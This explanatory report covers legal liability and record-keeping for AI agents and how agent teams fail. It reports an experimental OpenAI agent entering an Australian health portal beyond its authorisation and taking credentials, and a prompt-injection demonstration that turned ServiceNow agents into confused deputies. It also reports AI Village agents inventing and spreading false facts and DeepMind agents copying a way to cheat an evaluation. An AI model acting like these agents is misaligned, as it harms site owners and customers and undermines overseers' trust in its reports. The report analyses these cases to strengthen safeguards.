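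A lawyer can approve a type of action once instead of judging each action separately. The company's lawyer could review a translation service, sign a contract with it and add it to the approved list for CVs, and the software could then allow every later CV upload to that service. The approval is valid only while the facts it was based on stay the same, so the list should record the service's terms, its server locations and the permitted data, and the software should suspend the entry when any of these changes.

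## Who answers for an agent's action and how it is traced

A regulator can fine a company for what its agent did, and people the agent harmed can demand compensation. The agent cannot pay them because it is not a legal person. Responsibility usually falls on the deployer, but sometimes on the provider or the user who gave the instruction. The claimant has to establish what the agent did and who authorized it, but the records are often not enough to do either.

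### What an agent can make its deployer liable for

A customer can hold a company to what its software tells them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travel after his grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

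In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only answered questions. Still, if the appliance retailer's agent promised a customer a free repair, the retailer would probably struggle to disown the promise.

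Software can also form contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The harder cases involve terms that no person would have accepted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a trading platform let one company's software sell the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so.

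The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so the court asked what the programmer knew and intended when writing them. This test gives little guidance for an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that produced a particular order. A 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system. An optional clause stops the other party from relying on an action if that party should have known that the user did not expect it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

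When an agent enters another organisation's system, the courts have to decide whether the user or the company behind the agent accessed it. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that a judge temporarily blocked the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, after finding strong evidence that it broke the federal law against computer hacking. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban, holding that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

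Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that Amazon can still try to prove at trial that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

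The ruling should worry deployers more than it reassures them. An employer whose employee sends an agent to a supplier's website is in roughly the same position as Comet's users, and a court could treat the employer as the party that gained access. The ruling also depended on Comet needing a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so it offers little help when an agent visits a site nobody told it to visit.

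Separate liability rules cover defective products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A deployer that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability.

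Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. If a home-heating agent switches off the boiler during a frost and the pipes burst, the homeowner could claim from the agent's manufacturer. A company that loses money because its purchasing agent placed a bad order could not claim, nor could a person whose medical note was leaked claim for the leak alone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law decides most of these other claims.

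### The Australian health statistics portal

In June 2026, without any customer's direction, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the public can generate statistics about Australia's health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from the service, and wrote files to it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

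Most of the dates in the table come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these messages into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
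| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |

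OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell the agency. Albanese complained publicly about the delay, and OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that it is better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

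The first account was unreliable despite the extra month. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Accounts differed on whether the agent had broken in at all. Albanese said that it had found a way around repeated blocks. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the website suggested it was open to any visitor without a password, and that neither side had released the agent's logs. Three days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government sites in ways they were not authorised to. That admission and the vulnerability Services Australia confirmed make a wholly innocent explanation unlikely. But an agency that leaves a website unsecured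 bears some of the responsibility, and outsiders cannot judge how much without the logs.

Independent evidence exists only for a neighbouring target, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a Transluce report, found records of agents trying to break into the institute on 20 and 21 June. These attempts appear to have failed, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that the agents still obtained the file they wanted, which was public. Cable and colleagues attributed the attempts to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched those of a swarm the company had already acknowledged. They could not rule out successful attempts elsewhere because the public records are incomplete.

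Nobody has been penalised for the incident so far. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a formal report does not establish that the access was lawful. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose findings it has not published. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans legislation in 2027 with mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that the government will also consider an offence of "failure to prevent" such conduct. Such an offence could matter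 because hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to find when a company asked only for a statistic about skin medicines.

### Why responsibility can be hard to establish

OpenAI could at least search its own records, but for much other activity, investigators do not know whose records to request. One entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes apparent agent searches of historical newspapers and lists the model and operator as unknown.

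A company's own logs can also have gaps. Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI lost part of the audit logs it keeps for business customers, which record administrative changes such as a new user or a new access key. A setting went missing when engineers reorganised the software, and a separate fault disabled the monitoring that should have caught the problem. OpenAI learned of the loss from a customer. It could rebuild many entries from other data, but not the field that showed who had made each change. A customer that found an unfamiliar access key from January could probably learn when the key was created, but not who created it.

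Shared credentials have the same effect even when the log has no faults. If three of the retailer's agents and two of its employees use one service account, any of the five could have taken an action logged under that account. If the action happened outside working hours, that might rule out the employees, but perhaps not the other agents.

Even a complete log may not show which step caused an error. Suppose an agent orders the wrong pump after reading 40 documents, one of which is an outdated catalogue page. Investigators could rerun the task 200 times with the same documents and 200 times with the current catalogue page in place of the old one. If the agent orders the right pump 140 times in the first set and 190 times in the second, the old page accounts for about 50 of the 60 errors in the first set. That might satisfy a civil court, which generally decides on what is more likely than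 not, but it does not prove what caused this particular order. Investigators also cannot run the test if the provider has since withdrawn the model.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. The retailer needs 100 dishwashers and has room for 130. Its forecasting agent adds a margin of 20%, its purchasing agent adds another 20%, and the supplier's agent adds 20% for expected breakages, so 173 machines arrive. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the act in question. If any one agent had added nothing, 144 machines would have arrived, still more than the retailer has room for. By that test, none of the three margins caused the problem. Courts can avoid this result with other tests, such as whether each act contributed materially to the harm, but they developed those tests mostly for people and factories.

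### An order placed under an old spending limit

At 9:00 the retailer's purchasing agent starts work on an order for dishwashers and checks its spending limit, which is $20,000 per order. At 10:30 the finance manager cuts the limit to $10,000. At 11:15, after comparing suppliers all morning, the agent orders 30 machines at $500 each. The supplier's software accepts the $15,000 order.

The retailer probably has to pay. When an employee exceeds a spending limit, the law in many countries still binds the employer if the employer gave the other side good reason to believe the employee had authority. A court would very likely treat software similarly, since the supplier had accepted orders of this size before and didn't know about the new limit. If the finance manager had emailed the supplier about the limit at 10:35, the retailer would have a much better case.

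To recover the money from the agent's provider, the retailer would need a contract in which the provider promised that the agent would recheck its limits. More likely, the retailer's own engineers decided that one check at the start was enough. The finance manager reasonably assumed that the cut took effect at once.

If the log contains only the agent's check and the order, a reviewer sees a $15,000 purchase within a $20,000 limit and finds nothing wrong. A reviewer who compares the order with the current limit sees that the agent overspent by $5,000 and may blame the model. To find the actual fault, the reviewer needs the times of the check, the limit change and the order.

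To prevent this, the software that sends the order, not the model, should check the order again against the current limit when the agent commits the money. At 11:15 it would refuse the order and pass it to the finance manager, who might well approve it. A limit per order is not enough, because the agent could buy the same machines in two orders of $7,500. The retailer therefore also needs a daily limit, and the software must check it and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise two agents could each find $10,000 available at the same instant and spend $8,000 apiece.

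Fresh authorisation makes purchasing depend on the service that holds the limits. If the service fails, the retailer must either stop buying or let small orders through unchecked. The retailer can reasonably require the check only for steps with real consequences, such as paying, disclosing personal data, making a binding promise, deleting records or giving another agent authority, and skip it for steps such as reading a supplier's catalogue.

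### Records that make an action traceable

A separate identity for each agent shows which agent acted, but claimants and investigators also need a person to ask. The register entry should name an owner and a deputy, and the agent's authority should lapse if the owner leaves and nobody takes over. The owner must also be able to stop the agent. Other organisations usually can't check these identities, and Reid and colleagues include agent identity standards in the missing infrastructure that controls depend on.

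The log should follow a task from the first instruction to the final effect, using one reference number that every agent and tool passes on. For the dishwasher order, it would hold the employee's request, the model version, each authority check and its result, any approval, the order and the supplier's reply. The log itself also needs monitoring. After its audit logs failed, OpenAI added alerts for unexpected drops in the number of entries and a second place to store the details of who acted.

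Logs help only if someone reads them. OpenAI held evidence of the Australian access for weeks before a retrospective search of billions of runs found it. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. An automatic check on the few actions that reach outside systems would very probably cost less, though it would miss harm that looks like ordinary browsing.

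When two companies disagree about an order, each could have altered its own log. Digital signatures reduce this problem. The retailer's software uses a secret key to compute a short code from the order record, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since. The supplier signs its acceptance under the same reference number. In a dispute, the companies can match the two records without sharing the rest of their logs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, similarly uses signed "mandates" to record what a customer authorised an agent to buy.

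A signature does not show that the content is true, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. It also does not reveal that a company has left out a record, unless the records are numbered consecutively. Signed identities alone would have done little at the Australian portal, because an agent that works around restrictions may not identify itself. The website would also have to reject agents that don't identify themselves.

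### Who should bear the loss

Much of this debate applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. People disagree about who that is when an AI agent causes the loss.

Those who would hold the provider liable point out that it trained the model and can repair a fault once for all its customers. If a repair costs the provider $200,000 and a workaround costs each of 1,000 deployers $2,000, the repair costs a tenth of what the deployers would spend between them. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, partly because it would make developers take more care. The main objection is that the provider does not see the deployer's permissions or spending limits.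 It could not have prevented the $15,000 order, and if it had to cover such losses, it would raise prices for careful and careless customers alike.

The deployer knows those limits, chooses the task and profits from it. It is also the party the customer dealt with, which is why the result in *Moffatt* seems fair. But a small deployer can't test a large model properly, and it often has to accept the provider's standard contract, which sets a low cap on the provider's liability.

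Making the user bear the loss, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might, works best when the user gave a specific instruction and could foresee the result. A person who asks an agent to buy cat food can't be expected to know which automated visitors a shop allows. In evidence to the Australian inquiry, Kwon suggested that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but using it to allocate losses would make organisations bear losses caused by agents they did not invite.

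In each of these cases, whoever controlled the step that failed should answer for it. The retailer controlled the spending check and should bear the cost of the order. OpenAI was both provider and deployer of the agent that entered the Australian portal, and no outside user was involved, so nearly every view puts most of the responsibility on OpenAI. Responsibility is harder to assign when control is shared. If an injected instruction makes a complaints agent send out customer records, the provider could have made the model more resistant and the deployer could have removed a permission. It would be reasonable for the deployer to compensate the customers at once and then recover a share from the provider, but recovering that share depends on a contract that few small companies can negotiate.

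### How insurers have responded

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard US general liability wordings supplied by the data company Verisk. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks more broadly. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one customer more easily than losses at thousands of customers when a model they all use fails.

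Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy would not necessarily cover a single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received, because a chatbot can give some wrong answers and still match its tested accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which developed the AIUC-1 standard, links insurance to an audit of the agent.

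The retailer would probably have to absorb the cost of its dishwasher order. General liability insurance mostly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Cyber insurance usually requires a security failure, but here the retailer's own agent bought real goods at a fair price. Before giving the agent a spending limit, the retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether an unauthorised purchase counts as a loss and which records it would need to support a claim.

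## Interactions between agents inside one organisation

An organisation can inspect, change or stop any agent it runs, but not a supplier's or a customer's. Its own agents can still fail together even when each one does its part properly. An agent can misread what another sent, act on a request that the sender had no authority to make, drop a correct answer because other agents disagree, or rely on information that another agent made up.

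### Misread handoffs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 records of complete runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Human experts and a language model labelled the failures in these records. The resulting list has 14 types of failure in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results.

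Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures. The six types are an agent restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and taking actions that don't match its own reasoning.

The 32% is a share of observed failures, not of all handoffs. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. The agents in each team shared a coordinating program and a workspace, which agents bought separately by two departments would not. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the 14 failure types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. It adds others that do, such as when agents never discover a capability that one of them has.

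*ToMAS* (2026) notes that agents often fail to combine information spread among them even when every message arrives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe one cause as a deficient "theory of mind", meaning that an agent has wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference next week, plus two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent.

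| Detail | Free-text request | Structured form |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Sydney | Sydney |
| Date | "Next week" | The date, which the chatbot has looked up |
| Departure airport | Not mentioned, so the booking agent assumes head office | Empty, so the booking agent asks |
| Cabin class | Not mentioned, so the booking agent assumes an executive's fare | Empty, so the booking agent asks |

When the request is free text, the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, because the booking agent relies on assumptions that are usually correct and that nothing in the request contradicts. The form requires the chatbot to check with the contractor before anyone pays for a flight.

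The form helps only if agents leave unknown fields empty. If a chatbot guesses the head office airport, the error is harder to spot because the form looks complete. Each field should record whether its value came from the user, a company record or an agent's inference, and the software should refuse inferred values for anything that costs money. A box for remarks can cover needs that the designers did not foresee, such as a contractor's wheelchair, but it brings back some of the ambiguity.

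Sometimes it is better to have no handoff between agents. *ToMAS* cites comparisons in which simpler systems generally did better than teams of agents at equal cost, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations to ask first whether a fixed workflow would be enough.

### Borrowed authority

An agent that lacks a permission can ask a more trusted agent to act for it, just as a user with few permissions can. If the second agent assumes the request is authorised, it becomes a confused deputy. This can happen with or without an attacker. Reid and colleagues explain that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Neither agent exceeds its own permissions, so checking each one separately does not reveal the problem.

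ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and divide up tasks. In 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such platforms, showed how an attacker could exploit this. A user with few rights put an instruction in a support ticket. When an administrator later had a harmless ticket-sorting agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into one the user could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack worked because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket.

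Three default conditions made the recruitment possible: the available models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to the others. A team of ten agents has 90 possible pairings of requester and receiver (10 × 9), and few administrators will have considered them all. Splitting the same agents into two teams of five reduces the total to 40.

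ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it made the risk clearer in its documentation (The Hacker News, 2025). The company also emailed customers but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Aaron Costello, who found the problem for AppOmni, thinks customers should have to switch the feature on themselves.

ServiceNow's choice to make agents discoverable by default is defensible. Customers buy specialised agents so that they can pass work to each other, and Costello concedes that the only real fix, a human in the loop, would undercut the automation. An important setting that makes agents skip supervision is also off unless the customer enables it. But customers can't make decisions about discovery if they don't know they have the choice, and AppOmni says that agents are often grouped automatically without users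 realising it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, updated in June 2026, adds that some agents start automatically when a new customer installs a product. Activation is separate from discovery, but this means a customer can have agents to configure before choosing any. A reasonable compromise would be to hide agents that can change records or send email until an administrator makes them discoverable.

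The finding is a demonstration, and the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of deployed agents, classes it as risk research rather than an incident. Although AppOmni sells a product that detects such attacks, ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the technical part is hardly in doubt. AppOmni advises customers to require a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and to put agents with different duties in separate teams.

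### False agreement

Some organisations have several agents answer the same question and take the majority view. Suppose the retailer asks five agents whether a dishwasher is under warranty, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the vote is always unanimous but still right only 80% of the time. Somebody who sees only a 5–0 result cannot tell whether the agents reached their answers independently.

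Language models copy answers from their peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them answers from six simulated peers and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%.

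At those rates, a model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right on its own would lose about 38 correct answers if its peers were unanimously wrong and gain about 21 if they were unanimously right. Discussion can still help if the peers are right much more often than they are wrong. Qu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the peers gave answers without any reasoning and because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The effect also varied between models. When peers were unanimously wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%.

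A deployer's instructions can increase conformity among agents. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group had a private objection to a policy and an instruction to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Conformity stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. The instruction encouraged conformity, but a prompt that tells agents to be cooperative team members could plausibly have a similar but milder effect.

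Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent answers before seeing the others' answers, along with varying the order in which agents contribute. Qu and colleagues did not test a blind vote, but in their experiment the damage came after the models saw their peers' answers, and a blind vote would use only the answers given before that point. However, blind voting also prevents agents from usefully correcting each other, and it doesn't remove errors that similar models share. If the retailer's five agents split 3–2 on the warranty, the retailer should look up the purchase date instead of letting the agents discuss it.

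Reid and colleagues also suggest adding an agent that dissents. In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments of the 1950s, one correct ally cut people's conformity to a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 open models. They labelled each participant by group, such as blue or green, AI or human, or model family. Without labels, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer in 13.3% of trials.

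| Group giving the wrong answer | No dissenter | Correct dissenter from the model's own group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct dissenter from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other group, the models conformed more. The dissenter reduced conformity only when it belonged to the model's group and the majority did not.

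Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity in the condition without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Qu and colleagues found such prompts less effective. Reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and an extra round of reflection mostly made the models less willing to change any answer. A deployer that wants a devil's advocate should probably remove labels showing whose model is speaking and require the dissenter to point to a record that software can check.

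More discussion can make matters worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism between agents suppressed a correct minority view. Agents can also dissent unprompted. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation, and others copied it despite early reluctance, until some agents objected without human involvement. The agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

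### A contact list that never existed

False agreement ends with a vote or a decision, but agents that work together for weeks can also gradually lose an accurate shared understanding of the facts. This happens when one agent's error gets into the files and memories they all use.

This happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer and a memory and share a group chat. In spring 2025, four agents (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4) had the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name.

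All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline summarised by a language model, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. An organiser eventually wrote to the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the sign-ups and all of them had recorded them in memory.

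Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. AI Digest writes that it ended when the agents gave up and recognised the truth, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in. The event did take place, with 23 guests.

Using models from three companies did not prevent any of this. A mix of models helps when each one works out an answer separately, because they tend to make different mistakes. Here the mistake was peculiar to o3, which invented things more often than the others did, but the other agents never assessed the claim independently. They took it from the chat, found a file that seemed to confirm it, and wrote it into their own memories. By then all four had the same false evidence, and a different model could easily reach the same conclusion from it. Failing to find the list did not settle the matter either, because the list could have existed and been lost.

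The agents' memory made the error harder to correct. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents regularly condense their memories, which tends to preserve a conclusion and drop the doubts attached to it. In another incident, agents hallucinated a document and treated the human correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed that they had searched for the document, and they took this as evidence that it existed.

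In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the experiment an existence proof, not a controlled measurement. The organisers later removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, and GPT-5.2 had not shown the same failures by the end of the year. Kozobarich argues that better models will not be enough, and a later case supports this. Agents promoting a benefits eligibility checker received a polite, probably automated rejection from the charity Heifer International and recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling outsiders that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A company whose agents did this could face a claim for misrepresentation.

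Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, and regularly checking important facts against a source outside the agents' own records. Such a record would have shown that Sonnet created the file itself after o3's request, and that the file was empty. When a person corrects a false claim, the correction also has to reach every agent's memory and every file that repeats the claim, because a chat message leaves the old entries in place for the next session.

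### Delegation with limits

Delegation means giving another agent a task and some authority to carry it out. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing that authority at every step. Suppose the retailer's coordinating agent can read every order and refund up to $200 a day. To settle one complaint, it starts a worker agent that, for ten minutes, can read a single order and refund up to $80. If the worker starts a helper to find the delivery date, the helper can read that date but cannot issue refunds.

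Software outside the models has to issue these permissions and reject any that exceed the delegating agent's own. As with the purchasing limit, the software must also deduct the worker's $80 from the coordinator's $200. Otherwise, the coordinator could give five workers $200 each.

The same rule would have blocked AppOmni's attack. Sorting a ticket requires permission to read that ticket and set its category. If those permissions had been passed along with the request, any agent the sorting agent called would have been limited to them, whatever its usual permissions and whoever started the task. As with least privilege generally, a legitimate task that turns out to need more access has to wait until somebody grants it.

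Stopping an agent does not automatically stop the agents it has started. If the coordinator starts five workers and each worker starts four helpers, 26 agents are running. A command that stops only the coordinator leaves 25, some of which may still be able to issue refunds.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the stop signal to every agent below it. A crashed worker can stop the signal from reaching the agents below it, so the platform should keep its own record of which agent started which. The platform can then block new agents, cancel the credentials of all 26, end their processes and check that none is still running. As a backup, it can issue short-lived credentials and renew them only while the coordinator is running, so that an orphaned worker soon loses its access. Until then, a cap on the number of agents and their calls to other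 systems limits the damage.

A sudden stop can leave work half done. A worker might issue a refund and stop before recording it, and its replacement might then pay the customer again. Each refund should therefore carry a reference number that the payment system accepts only once. The retailer can rehearse a sudden stop in a test system by stopping the coordinator during a refund, restarting the task, and checking that the original 26 agents have stopped and the customer has received one payment.

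## Interactions between agents of different organisations

The retailer can stop all 26 of its own agents, but not a supplier's or a customer's. When agents of different organisations interact, each serves a different principal, and neither organisation can see how the other's agent works. Some failures arise because the agents misunderstand each other, and others because each serves its own principal well.

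### Three levels of shared governance

Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels by the minimum governance that two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under shared rules, which they negotiate or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace. In an open environment, no common authority governs the agents, and a deployer may not know whether the other party is an agent or who runs it.

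| Level | Example | What the retailer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Its forecasting agent passes an order to its purchasing agent | Inspect, test, change or stop either agent | Little, apart from the products it buys |
| Several organisations share rules | Its purchasing agent orders from a supplier's agent on a marketplace | Limit and monitor its own agent | Agreed definitions, joint tests, matching records and a way to dispute orders |
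| No one governs the whole | Its purchasing agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the web | Restrict what its agent can read, spend and promise, or refuse to deal | Identity checks and reputation records, which may not exist |

Each level has the risks of the one before it but fewer controls. If the forecasting agent requests too many dishwashers, the retailer can correct the request. Once a supplier has accepted the order, cancelling it requires the supplier's cooperation or a dispute procedure. If the seller is unknown, it may have disappeared with the payment.

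Testing is also harder when agents belong to different organisations. The retailer can run all its own agents together in a sandbox, but to test them with a supplier's agent it needs the supplier to take part. Otherwise it has to simulate the supplier's agent, and the test's reliability depends on how closely the simulation matches the real agent's behaviour. In an open environment, the retailer doesn't know in advance which agents its own will meet, so it doesn't know which ones to simulate.

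*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), guidance from Australia's National AI Centre, advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents interact. When an agent deals with anonymous parties, the organisation should assume that those parties may attack or manipulate the agent. Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs for open environments. A deployer can give the agent a narrow job and few tools, or give it broad freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and trust. The infrastructure for the second design is still largely immature, so most deployers should probably choose the first.

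Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a level by choosing to operate there, but a customer's agent can move the organisation to a different level without that choice. Suppose the retailer built its service agent for people typing in a chat window. If a customer sends a shopping agent instead, the two agents share some rules when the customer has logged in and accepted terms of use that cover agents, and none when the customer is anonymous. The retailer may not notice that it is dealing with an agent, because people and agents both send ordinary text. A person might give up after three refused requests for a discount, while an agent can open 500 chats and word each request differently.

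The retailer chose to offer a public chat, but it had human users in mind. It should therefore assess any publicly accessible agent as if that agent operated in an open environment, and require a login before the agent discusses refunds or changes an account.

An outsider can also make an agent communicate outside the environment its deployer planned for. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a prompt injection made an agent add a chat connection that let an attacker's bot send it messages over Telegram. A fixed list of permitted connections would block this.

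### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains the most widely used classification of these failures. It sorts them by whether the agents have the same goal and whether cooperation between them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when a retailer's agent and a courier's agent book different days for the same delivery. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two buyers' agents outbid each other until both overpay. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where they should compete, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high.

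The distinction between these failures matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. Letting agents exchange more information usually helps them coordinate a delivery, but it could also help sellers' agents coordinate prices.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to several kinds of failure.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | A supplier's agent knows that a model is about to be discontinued |
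| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group | One popular price-comparison agent changes its ranking, and hundreds of buyers' agents change supplier |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour | Firms keep the negotiating agents that win the best terms, including those that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two pricing agents chase each other's prices up and down |
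| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises | A buyer refuses a good offer because it cannot rely on delivery |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Agents with separate specialisms together complete a task that none could do alone |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attack | An attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests to different agents |

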